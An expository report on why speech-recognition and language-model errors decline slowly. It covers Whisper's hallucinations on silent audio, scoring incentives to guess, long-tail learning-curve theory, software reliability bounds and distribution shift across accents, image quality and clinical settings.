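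Whisper improved after that. In December 2023 it invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Newer tests use clips with no speech, which are harder, so their much higher rates don't mean that Whisper has become worse. In Zolkepli's tests, a later version, large-v3, produced text for 62% of silent clips and 97% of music clips. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026), large-v3 produced text for 76% of recordings of city noise, even with Whisper's filter for clips without speech turned on. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports 95% for the same model and the same collection of sounds, probably because it applies a different filtering rule.

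Speech recognisers from developers other than OpenAI also produce text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, on recordings that contained only noise. The recognisers produced text for 25% to 29% of the recordings.

One remedy is to train the model on noise with empty transcripts, but this can also make it miss real speech. The Malaysian company Mesolitica did this, and Zolkepli found that one of its versions of Whisper wrote words for only 17% of silent clips. But it also recognised just 41% of the test phrases that people might really say, compared with 70% for large-v3, so it had learned to write less without learning to tell noise from speech.

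Zolkepli therefore collected the phrases that Whisper tends to invent and recorded them with a synthetic voice, so that the training data would also include clips for which "thank you for watching" was the correct transcript. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these clips. The clips reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recognition of real phrases in 32. The best model produced words for one of the 42 silent clips and recognised 83% of the phrases. However, when tested on real recordings that an earlier model had failed on, it still produced words for 48% of those without a voice.

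Such gaps can pass from one model to the next. Developers often train new speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the invented ones. Zolkepli points out that this filter removes the clips that could have taught the new model to write nothing.

### Why language models guess

Language models produce plausible answers even when they lack the information to answer correctly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argue that both training and testing encourage this.

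Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can work out the spelling of a new word from similar words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from another's. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every statement in the training data is true, so removing false statements would not be enough to prevent these errors.

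A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero. The team examined ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Word error rate has the same flaw, because a missing drug name and a wrong one each count as one error, although the missing name is much safer. Developers who minimise word error rate will therefore prefer software that guesses to software that leaves a gap.

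Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be and setting the penalty for wrong answers accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so guessing is worthwhile only when the probability p of being right is above t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and writing "hydralazine" with 70% confidence earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same guess loses two points on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 9), so the model does better by leaving a gap.

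The main reply is that test scores are not the only incentive. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025) that people would abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know. His argument is plausible for casual questions but weaker for medical records. The transcriptionists in Zhou's study already typed question marks where they couldn't understand a word, and hospitals paid for that service.

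A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Otherwise it may just answer less often, as Mesolitica's version of Whisper did when it produced no text for both noise and real speech.

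## Why rare cases are learned and fixed slowly

A system can fail even when its input is clear and its training data is accurate, because the data may not include the case it has to handle. Suppose a dictation program has learned several thousand drug names from transcripts, and a doctor dictates the name of a drug that appears in none of them. One more transcript with that name might prevent the error. But the developers don't know which drug the next doctor will mention, and most of the transcripts they add will contain names the program has already learned.

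### Hutter's model of a learner that only memorises

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Marcus Hutter of DeepMind worked out how fast errors fall for a very simple learner. The learner stores every training example with its correct answer, repeats that answer when the same case comes up again, and gets every new case wrong.

Number the cases from the most common to the rarest, and let θ_i be the share of use that case i makes up. Case i causes an error on the next input if that input is case i, which has probability θ_i, and if none of the n training examples was case i, which has probability (1 − θ_i)^n. Adding this up over all cases gives

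expected error after n examples = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

How fast the error rate falls depends on each case's share of total use. Hutter's main example is a Zipf law, in which the share of case i is proportional to i^−(1+a). The smaller a is, the more of total use rare cases make up. A simple version with a = 1 gives case i a share of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the most common case makes up half of all use, the next a sixth and the next a twelfth.

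In n random examples, a case with a share of 1/n turns up once on average. The learner has probably seen the more common cases and missed the rarer ones. In the simple version, the share of case k is roughly 1/k², which equals 1/n when k is about √n. After 10,000 examples, the learner therefore knows roughly the 100 most common cases. The cases beyond rank k have a combined share of 1/(k + 1), which here is 1/101, or about 1%. The full sum gives 0.89%, because the boundary between seen and unseen cases isn't sharp.

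The same steps work for any a above zero. The boundary moves out in proportion to n^(1/(1+a)), and the share of use beyond rank k is proportional to k^(−a). Combining the two gives

expected error ≈ c n^(−b), with b = a/(1 + a)

This is the learning curve from the start of the report without a floor. The constant c is 0.886 when a = 1.

| a | b | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
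|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 8 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| 1/10 | 1/11 | about 2,000 times as much | 100 billion times as much |

Hestness and colleagues measured a b of 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.13 for translation. If a long tail alone explained these slow declines, a would be about 0.43 for speech recognition and about 0.15 for translation.

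A curve like this soon looks flat on linear axes. Suppose a = 1 and developers collect 10,000 random examples every year. The error rate is 0.89% after the first year, 0.63% after the second and 0.40% after the fifth. During the tenth year it falls only from 0.295% to 0.280%, which is one fewer error in about 6,600 cases.

Error falls slowly because some cases are rarer than others. If there were 1,000 equally common cases, the error would be about e^(−n/1000), which is 37% after 1,000 examples and 0.005% after 10,000. Novikov distinguishes between removing a fixed share of the uncertainty with each trial, as in this example, and gradually working through a tail of rare situations.

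A long tail can't produce an error floor in this model, because every case turns up eventually. If the list of cases is finite, the error falls faster once only the rarest cases are left. Hutter saw this when he applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book, where the error curve was close to n^(−b) for moderate n and then dropped below it. Noisy labels would add a floor but leave the exponent for Zipf data unchanged.

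Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but believes it captures at least one true reason for the slow curves.

### Estimating how many cases are still unseen

Hutter's sum requires the share of every case, which nobody knows for a real product. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does not need these shares. An evaluator counts the cases that appear exactly once in n examples and divides by n to estimate the chance that the next example will be a case that did not appear in those n examples.

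Suppose a clinic has recorded 10,000 drug mentions, and 120 of them name drugs that appear only once. If we remove one mention at random and train a system on the other 9,999, that mention's drug will be new to the system only if the mention was one of the 120, so the chance is 1.2%. In Hutter's notation, the expected number of cases that appear exactly once in n examples is Σ n θ_i (1 − θ_i)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives his expected error after n − 1 examples.

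The divisor is the total number of examples, including repeats, not the number of distinct cases. In Hutter's book sample, more than half of the distinct words appeared only once, but the chance that the next word would be new was much lower than half because common words such as "the" make up much of the text.

The estimate doesn't require a list of all existing drugs, but it depends on what counts as the same case. If the clinic treats each combination of drug and dose as a separate case, more cases will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate also assumes that future inputs come from the same mix as the old ones, so it can't account for a drug that comes onto the market next month. Kalai and colleagues' result on language models and birthdays relies on the same quantity.

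### Why a learner has to memorise rare examples

A case that appears only once in the training data could be a genuine rare case or a mistake, and one example isn't enough to tell which. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) argues that when data have a long tail, a learner must memorise such examples to come close to the best possible accuracy.

Although each case seen only once is rare, together these cases affect the error rate. In the simple version of Hutter's model, 10,000 examples contain about 89 cases that appear exactly once, and these make up 0.44% of future use. A cautious learner that ignores them because they might be mistakes has an error rate of 1.33% instead of 0.89%, or about 50% more errors.

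But memorising rare examples means memorising their mistakes too. In the hydralazine and hydroxyzine example, the correct name could outweigh the wrong one because the training data had many recordings of the same kind. If a drug appears only once and the transcriber misspelled it, the system learns the misspelling. Random mistakes that hardly affect common cases can therefore persist in the answers to rare ones.

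### Model size and computing power

Hutter's model covers only the amount of data. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends the reasoning to model size and computing power. It treats learning as a boundary that moves along the list of cases from common to rare. The error is the share of use that lies beyond the boundary. A model with M adjustable parameters has room for a number of cases proportional to M^g, where g is at most 1 and depends on how efficiently the design uses its parameters. The error then falls as M^(−ga). Computing power matters because training adjusts a model less often for rare cases, so a short training run leaves them unlearned.

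With a = 1/2 and g = 1, cutting error tenfold takes 100 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as much data. The scarcest resource sets the boundary, so adding only parameters or only data soon stops helping. This would explain why the smaller speech models that Hestness and colleagues trained levelled off while larger ones kept improving on the same recordings.

Zou and colleagues also relax the assumption that seeing a case once is enough to learn it. If the learner must see each case ten times, it needs roughly ten times as much data to reach a given error rate, but the exponent b stays the same. Similarly, the cautious learner in the last example makes 50% more errors at any large n, so its error rate falls at the same relative speed.

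Errors on rare cases can also do more harm than errors on common ones. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives case i a frequency proportional to i^(−z) and a contribution to the total harm that falls as i^(−w). The expected harm from unseen cases then falls as n^(−(w−1)/z), where n is the amount of data. With z = w = 2, the exponent is 1/2, the same as Hutter's. If w is only 1.5, because mistakes on rarer drugs tend to do more harm, the exponent is 1/4, and a tenfold cut in harm takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. Serious errors could therefore fall much more slowly than errors overall.

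Real training runs provide some support for these formulas. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of five sizes on four amounts of text and measured their *loss*, which is high when a model gives little probability to the word that comes next. The standard formula, Chinchilla, has separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that extra data helps small and large models equally. In the experiments, extra data helped large models more. Xu and colleagues fitted several formulas to the results from the three smaller amounts of text and used them to predict the loss on the largest. Chinchilla's typical error was 0.031, compared with 0.015 for a formula derived from skills with Zipf frequencies, which has one parameter fewer, and 0.006 for a more flexible version of that formula.

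In the flexible formula, b was 0.125 for data, so halving the removable loss takes 256 times as much text. But the better fit mainly shows that model size and data limit each other, which a theory without rare skills might also predict. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested the role of rarity more directly. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, into which they inserted two invented tasks. One was to compare pairs of symbols that had a hidden order, and the other was a kind of clock arithmetic. The frequency of the tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples in each training batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller ones did. They also solved examples that weren't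 in the training data, so they hadn't just memorised the answers.

The smaller models seem to have failed because they forgot the rare examples. Training on a rare example changes a few of the model's parameters, and in a small model, training on common text changes them back before the next rare example arrives. Huang and colleagues tested this by inserting the same number of examples either evenly or in bursts, and the models learned the task less well when there were long gaps between bursts. Hutter's learner never forgets, so it probably makes rare cases look easier for small models than they are.

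### Whether combining parts removes the long tail

The most serious objection to Hutter's account is that modern systems don't learn whole cases one at a time. A speech recogniser can transcribe sentences that nobody has said before, because it has learned the individual words. It can often spell an unfamiliar surname from its sounds. If a case is made of common parts, its rarity may not matter.

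In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) accept that pure memorisation can't explain generalisation. They generated artificial data from a grammar to study what happens when a system can combine parts. Each label expands into symbols, which expand into further symbols until they form the input. A neural network then has to recover the label from the input.

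When all the grammar's rules are equally common, the network learns them at about the same time, and the error drops steeply. In one setting, the grammar has 25 labels and can produce 390,625 different inputs, but the theory predicts that a network needs only around 16,000 examples. So it can classify most inputs correctly without having seen them, which is consistent with the objection.

When the rules follow a Zipf law, however, the error again falls slowly. After a long initial phase, it falls as n^(−a/(1+a)), exactly as in Hutter's model. The network no longer needs to be trained on every input, but it still needs examples of every rule, and some rules are rare. The network also gets an input wrong if it hasn't learned every rule behind it, so the error grows with the number of parts. Similarly, if a dictation program had learned 99.9% of the words doctors use, about a quarter of 300-word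 notes would still contain a word it hadn't learned, assuming such words were spread at random.

The result is different when the task is to predict the next symbol, which is how developers train language models. The exponent then depends on how many different symbols the grammar has, how many rules apply to each symbol and how many symbols each rule produces. The Zipf law affects only the details of the curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for real text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict the exponent from how quickly the statistical link between words weakens with distance and how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. More data lets a model use connections between words that are further apart. Their predictions make no reference to rare words,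 but they closely matched the learning curves of small language models trained on simple stories and Wikipedia articles.

Errors can fall slowly even when the data has no long tail of rare cases. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes small language models trained on random walks through a network of 8,000 points, where no points or connections are much rarer than others. The loss still followed a curve of the form n^(−b) above a floor. The shape of a company's error curve therefore can't show that rare cases are the reason it falls slowly.

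Those studies measure average loss, however, and a theory that predicts the average correctly may still be wrong about rare words. Borodin and colleagues tested a speech recogniser that could build any word from familiar pieces, yet it missed very rare words about 20 times as often as common ones. Spelling variants are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Common words can also be hard to predict when they follow unusual text. Xu and colleagues examined where an improved training method helped their largest model most. The correct next word was often an ordinary one such as "and" or "to", which was hard to predict because the text before it contained something unusual, such as a rare name or a mixture of scripts.

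Combining parts therefore helps most when the answer follows from what the system has already learned. A new surname may follow the same spelling rules as others in its language, but the correct dose of an unfamiliar drug doesn't follow from its name, so the system has to learn it from an example or look it up.

### Faults that surface once in thousands of years

Developers also repair faults after release, when users report failures. In a 1984 study of this process at IBM, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, E. N. Adams found that many faults each surfaced only once in thousands of years of running time.

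People notice such rare faults only because many customers run the same program. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years on a single machine causes about one a year across 5,000 machines. If a program has 1,000 such faults, each machine fails about once every five years. Fixing one of them lengthens each machine's average time between failures by less than two days.

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived an upper limit on a program's failure rate after a given amount of use. They assumed that the program starts with N faults, that fault i causes failures at a constant rate r_i, and that developers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure.

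The chance that fault i is still there after running time t is e^(−r_i t). Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

r_i e^(−r_i t)

This is small for a frequent fault, which developers have almost certainly repaired by then, and small for a very rare fault, which hardly ever causes a failure. To find the largest possible contribution, set the derivative with respect to r_i to zero:

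e^(−r_i t) (1 − r_i t) = 0, so r_i = 1/t

At that rate, the contribution is 1/(e t), where e is 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so for all N faults together

failure rate after time t ≤ N/(e t)

A program that starts with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours should therefore fail no more than once every 272 hours on average. After 100,000 hours, the limit is once every 2,720 hours. Calculating these limits doesn't require knowing how often each fault causes failures.

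Each term in this derivation has nearly the same form as a term in Hutter's sum, with running time in place of training examples. The limit falls as 1/t, faster than Hutter's n^(−b), because the number of faults, N, is finite. The limit becomes less useful as N grows. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that if a program had infinitely many infinitely rare faults, repairs wouldn't lower the failure rate at all.

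The limit is usually pessimistic, because it is reached only if every fault has a failure rate of 1/t. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five powers of ten, the actual failure rate is about 4.2 times lower than the limit. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, a later paper by Bishop and Bloomfield, cites research suggesting that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, which allows a lower limit.

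Bishop and Bloomfield compared their original limit with old test data from three versions of a program, which had 31 distinct faults between them. Most times to the next failure were longer than the predicted minimum. The test was favourable because they knew the number of faults from the results and the inputs came from a stable random source.

The limit still applies reasonably well when some of the assumptions fail. If developers need to see five failures before they can find a fault, the limit is five times as high. If a repair introduces a new fault, it replaces the old one in the calculation, and the long-run limit stays about the same. A change in how people use the program can temporarily raise the failure rate above the limit by exposing faults that earlier use never reached.

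In a neural network, developers usually can't repair one error without affecting other outputs, because the same parameters produce them all. For example, when Mesolitica trained Whisper to stop inventing text during silence, the model also got worse at recognising real phrases. It is also unclear how to count the faults in a neural network. If its errors come from a long tail of cases it hasn't learned, the number of faults, N, may be so large that the limit is of no practical use.

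### Karpathy's "march of nines"

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that reliability is a "march of nines", in which each further nine takes the same amount of work. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years.

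Each nine of reliability cuts the error rate tenfold, so the models above can be used to check the claim. The table shows what each further nine requires when examples or failures arrive at random.

| How the frequencies of cases fall | Total data or running time | New cases to learn or repair |
|---|---|---|
| By a constant factor from each case to the next | 10 times as much | As many as for the previous nine |
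| Zipf law with a = 1 | 100 times as much | 10 times as many |
| Zipf law with a = 1/2 | 1,000 times as much | 100 times as many |

Karpathy's rule fits the top row if "work" means the number of repairs. Suppose there are 23 faults in every tenfold range of failure rates. After 1,000 hours of use, the program fails about once every 100 hours. The developers have to repair about 23 more faults to reduce this to once every 1,000 hours, and another 23 for the next tenfold improvement. His description of the work as patching "pockets of behavior" suggests he means something like this.

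But finding the 23 faults takes ten times as much running time at each stage. A company whose fleet grows tenfold every few years can collect that running time in about the same number of years at each stage, so its engineers may feel that every nine takes equally long. With a fixed number of cars, each nine would take about ten times as long as all the driving before it. Under a Zipf law, the number of repairs would also grow with each nine.

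The claim is also hard to test because Karpathy didn't define the work or say which error rate he was counting. He was recalling one project and wasn't sure whether it had gained two nines or three. His account is useful evidence that progress continued long after the first impressive demonstrations, but weak evidence that each nine takes the same effort.

Patel objected that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which current models already have, so moving a model into a new line of work might be more like taking a finished self-driving car to another city. This applies the earlier objection about combining parts to whole jobs. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he thought the models still had many gaps to fill.

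Developers can do better than the table by looking for rare cases instead of waiting for them. It takes about a million random recordings to find one example of a one-in-a-million case, but a developer who knows about the case can record it in an afternoon. Zolkepli did this with the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a rare task may be cheaper than training a larger model. But this only works for cases that developers have thought of or that have already caused a failure someone noticed.

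## Changes in inputs, users and uses

Hutter's learner and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that future inputs come from the same mix as past ones. But people buy new microphones, move to other departments and start using software for new kinds of work. The error rate can then rise or stop falling even though the software is as good as before or better.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

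*Shift Happens* (2021) and *SHIFT15M* (2021) sort such changes by what happens to the relation between the input x and the correct answer y.

| What changes | Formal condition | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | P(x) changes, P(y given x) stays the same | Covariate shift | A library that used to scan its pages starts photographing them with a phone |
| The proportions of cases | P(y) changes, P(x given y) stays the same | Prior probability shift or target shift | A doctor moves to a clinic that prescribes different drugs |
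| The right answer for the same input | P(y given x) and P(x given y) both change | Concept shift | A British hospital adopts American dictation software, and "color" should now be "colour" |

Each change needs a different remedy. When only the inputs change, the old training examples are still correct, but the system also needs examples of the new inputs.

When the proportions change, a correction based on Bayes' theorem can be enough. In the earlier example, doctors at one clinic meant hydralazine in 70% of the recordings where a cough made it sound like hydroxyzine. If doctors at a skin clinic mean it in only 20% of such recordings, software that still writes hydralazine every time will be wrong in the other 80%. The correction multiplies the old probability of each drug by its new share and divides the result by its old share. Hydralazine goes from 70% to 20% and hydroxyzine from 30%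 to 80%, so the software writes hydroxyzine and its error rate on these recordings falls to 20% without retraining.

Concept shift is generally the hardest to adapt to, because the relation between input and answer has changed in an unknown way. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) point out in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that audio can't determine whether to write "color" or "colour", or "Mr." or "mister". A better microphone wouldn't help, because the system needs information that isn't in the audio, such as a setting for British spelling.

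These changes often happen together. The move from dictation to ambient scribes, for example, changed the audio, the mix of words and the rule for what belongs in the text.

### The same pages in good and bad images

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on changed inputs. Its test set, PureDocBench, has 1,475 pages, including invoices, medical records and contracts. Language models wrote the pages as code, which a browser turned into clean images. The reference answers came from the same code, and people checked them.

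The researchers then made two worse versions of every page. For the digital version, they simulated damage such as ageing, photocopying and uneven lighting. For the real version, they photographed prints, photocopies or screens with a phone, or sent screenshots through social media, which compresses them. The content and the reference answers stayed the same, so any difference in a model's score comes from the image quality.

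The test covered 58 models of three types. Pipeline models first find the blocks on a page and then read each one. End-to-end models turn the whole page into text in a single step. General models can also answer questions and do other tasks. The scores use the same formula as OmniDocBench, so one point does not equal one percent of characters.

| Type of model | Number of models | Mean score on clean pages | Points lost on digital version | Points lost on real version |
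|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 13 | 67 | 5.17 | 14.23 |
| End-to-end | 19 | 69 | 4.14 | 12.99 |
| General | 26 | 70 | 1.84 | 9.30 |
| All | 58 | 69 | 3.34 | 11.61 |

The three types did about equally well on clean pages, so the general models' smaller losses don't come from a lower starting point. Their training data may have included more varied photographs. Pipeline models may also lose more accuracy because they locate blocks before reading them, so a block missed on a crooked page is never read. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

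The best model also depends on the image. TeleOCR scored highest on clean pages (87.2) but only 69.1 on the real version. Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked sixth on clean pages (80.0) and first on the real version (75.7). A company that tested models on clean scans and then let customers send in phone photographs could easily pick the wrong one.

Bad images explain only part of the errors. The average model falls about 31 points short of a perfect score on clean pages and 43 points short on real photographs of them, so nearly three quarters of the shortfall is present even with clean pages. On one clean page, a model changed a shipping total from $426,370 to $420,370.

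The experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy drops in ordinary use, because that depends on how many bad images people submit. If photographs and compressed screenshots rose from 10% to 50% of a company's pages and the rest were clean, the average model's score would fall by 4.6 points. The pages are also artificial, with little handwriting and few historical books. Even people find 83 of the real images very difficult to read, though leaving them out hardly changes the ranking.

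### Accents, age and noise

In speech recognition, the inputs also change when different people start using the software. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent (American in seven sets, southern British in one) with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish speakers to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

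The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, which covers British Isles accents, it grew again with the last few releases. The newest system, which Meta released in November 2025, had a gap of 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period.

This is weaker evidence of a standstill than it sounds. With only 16 systems, a rank correlation must be about 0.5 or stronger to be significant, so a modest decline in the other six sets could have gone unnoticed. The systems also come from different developers with different aims. The biggest setback was a 65-point rise in the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, between a version of OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and the rise would not have affected anyone who kept using Whisper.

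Metzger and colleagues think the gap persists because most of the developers' tests don't cover accents. Only 12 of the 61 English evaluations in these systems' technical reports consider accents in any way. A developer who doesn't test an accent won't notice when a new version gets worse at it.

Some of these errors are avoidable. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 test of four commercial systems on word lists read by 16 people from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for White speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama people and 23% for Mexican American speakers. But Amazon's system had an error rate of 13% for its worst group, lower than any other system's rate for any group, so the recordings contained information that the other systems didn't use. The exact rates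 are unreliable because each group had only four speakers.

Age can matter more than accent. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven systems on several kinds of difficult speech.

| English speakers | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 50 or over | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| People with non-native accents | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Children | 18.2% | 29.4% |

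Human annotators got an average of 4.7% wrong on samples from the benchmark, so most of its speech is intelligible. Simulating a speaker 4 to 16 metres from the microphone raised the average error rate on English sentences read aloud from 4.1% to 15.8%.

Artificial test data can hide such problems. Whisper got 21.7% of words wrong in real children's speech but only 3.7% when a synthetic child's voice spoke the same sentences. In PureDocBench, simulated damage lowered the models' scores less than a third as much as real photographs and screenshots did.

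Clinics combine several of these difficulties. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on 162 psychiatric interviews that staff at an Indian hospital had recorded on phones, often in busy wards. The best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a word error rate of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada, a language of southern India.

The team used another system, from the Indian company Sarvam, to compare groups of speakers. Its median error rate was 57% for patients and 50% for doctors, and the rate was higher for patients in all three languages. Dictation software only has to transcribe the doctor, but an ambient scribe has to transcribe the patient too. The study included only seven doctors and therapists, so their individual voices may account for part of the gap.

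Kumar and colleagues also found a higher error rate for patients without a degree (43%) than for graduates (38%). Much of this difference seems to come from language. Sarvam's system did best in English, and about two thirds of the English interviews were with graduates, compared with a quarter of the Hindi ones and a fifth of the Kannada ones. Within English, patients without a degree had a slightly lower error rate (32%) than graduates (33%). The gap was about two points in Hindi and five in Kannada.

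### How much of an apparent loss is real

An unchanged system can also seem to get worse over time. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of one such decline was real.

Researchers trained neural networks to locate people in an old silver mine in Germany, where satellite navigation doesn't work. Minerals in the rock distort the earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each part of the mine, and a phone's magnetic sensor can measure the differences. The networks chose between 95 options, most of which combined a stretch of tunnel about 25 metres long with a walking direction. The researchers calculated how often the network was right when it chose each option, then averaged these percentages over all 95.

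Thirty-four months later, they tested the same networks, without retraining, on new recordings. A surveyor whose earlier recordings they had used for testing but not for training made the new ones with a newer phone model. For the best way of representing the magnetic field, the median score fell from 65.6% to 18.7%.

| Source of the drop | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Options that were no longer accessible | 23.5 |
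| Confusion with neighbouring stretches of tunnel | 21.4 |
| Remainder | 2.1 |

Half of the drop came from the way the score is calculated. Part of the mine was closed to the surveyor, so 53 of the 95 options could never be the right answer, and each counted as zero in the average. The networks scored 42.2% on the other 42 options, which becomes 18.7% when averaged over all 95.

The next 21.4 points are harder to interpret. Someone had removed the markers that divided the tunnel into stretches, so the team had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks. A network could therefore give the right location and still disagree with the new reference answer. Accepting neighbouring stretches as correct raises the score to 63.6%, but this also counts real mistakes as correct, and random guessing would produce about half the gain.

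The real loss is therefore probably more than 2.1 points. Platte and colleagues defend only an upper limit of about 23 points, which assumes that no confusion came from misplaced markers. This limit includes any effect of the new phone's sensor as well as changes in the magnetic field. The new recordings also come from just two walks through the mine.

Changing the phone and the person lowered scores sharply even when no time had passed. The team trained 112 network designs in three ways and tested them on recordings from the original visit. The median score was 99.2% when the training and test data came from the same recordings, 79.7% when they came from different phones, and 53.2% when they came from different phones and different people. The first figure is misleadingly high because the recordings were cut into overlapping pieces, so nearly identical pieces ended up in both the training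 and the test data.

A hospital could misread its own results in the same way. Suppose it averages its dictation software's accuracy over a fixed list of 200 drugs and counts a drug as zero if no doctor mentions it. If doctors stop prescribing half the drugs, the score halves even though the software works as well as before.

### When better software gets harder work

A growing share of hard recordings can hide an improvement in a dictation program. Suppose a new version lowers the error rate from 2% to 1% on easy recordings and from 20% to 15% on hard ones, while hard recordings grow from 10% to 20% of use. The overall error rate stays at 3.8%.

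before: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

after: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%

Testing each version on each mix separates the effect of the new version from that of the new mix.

| Version | 10% hard recordings | 20% hard recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| New | 2.4% | 3.8% |

The new version makes 37% fewer errors on the old mix and 32% fewer on the new mix. A company that tracks only its overall error rate sees only the 3.8% in the top left and bottom right cells. To fill in the other two cells, it needs the error rate of each version on each kind of recording.

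The share of hard recordings at which an improvement disappears from the average is

share = (old overall rate − new easy rate) / (new hard rate − new easy rate)

In this example, the share of hard recordings that cancels out the improvement is (3.8 − 1) / (15 − 1), or 20%. If the new version had halved the error rate on hard recordings to 10%, their share would have to reach 31%. A large improvement on hard cases is therefore difficult for a change in inputs to cancel out.

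This mechanism can explain a real plateau only if people give better systems harder work, and there is some reason to expect that they do. Ambient scribes take on conversations that earlier dictation software handled badly. Tay and colleagues point out that voice agents now use transcripts to look up information and carry out actions, so speech recognition has to cope with interruptions, phone lines and one-word commands.

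People also adapt to bad software. In a 2021 study by Mengesha and colleagues, African Americans reported changing how they spoke so that speech recognisers would understand them (cited in Mojarad and Tang, 2026, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*). If a better recogniser lets them speak naturally, its recordings will be harder to transcribe than its predecessor's, even though they come from the same people.

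But none of these studies compared the work a product received before and after an upgrade, so the idea that better systems get harder work remains a conjecture. New uses may result more from falling prices than from better accuracy. The work can also get easier, for example if people with strong accents stop using the software or a hospital sends its worst recordings to human transcriptionists. A company could check its own product by having people sort a random sample of recordings by difficulty each month.

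### Whether larger training sets solve the problem

One objection is that distribution shift matters less than it used to, because developers now train on so much data that few inputs are really new. OpenAI, for example, trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech. Some of the results support this. The general models lost the least on PureDocBench, and every system that Tay and colleagues tested had an error rate below 7% on non-native English accents.

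The same team's Chinese results also show how much the right data may help. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio got 7.5% of characters wrong on regional accents of Mandarin, while the next best system got 37.9% wrong. Tay and colleagues think Qwen2-Audio probably had broader Chinese training data.

But a large training set can lack variety. Metzger and colleagues note that VoxPopuli, the collection of European Parliament recordings, has 1,800 hours of transcribed speech but only 29 hours of accented English. Mojarad and Tang cite research finding that African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text. More data in the same proportions would mostly add speech that the systems already recognise well.

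Mojarad and Tang tested whether larger or better-trained models handle two features of a dialect better, using 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. The features were leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with each feature didn't consistently shrink. So the average error rate can fall while a group of speakers remains at a disadvantage.

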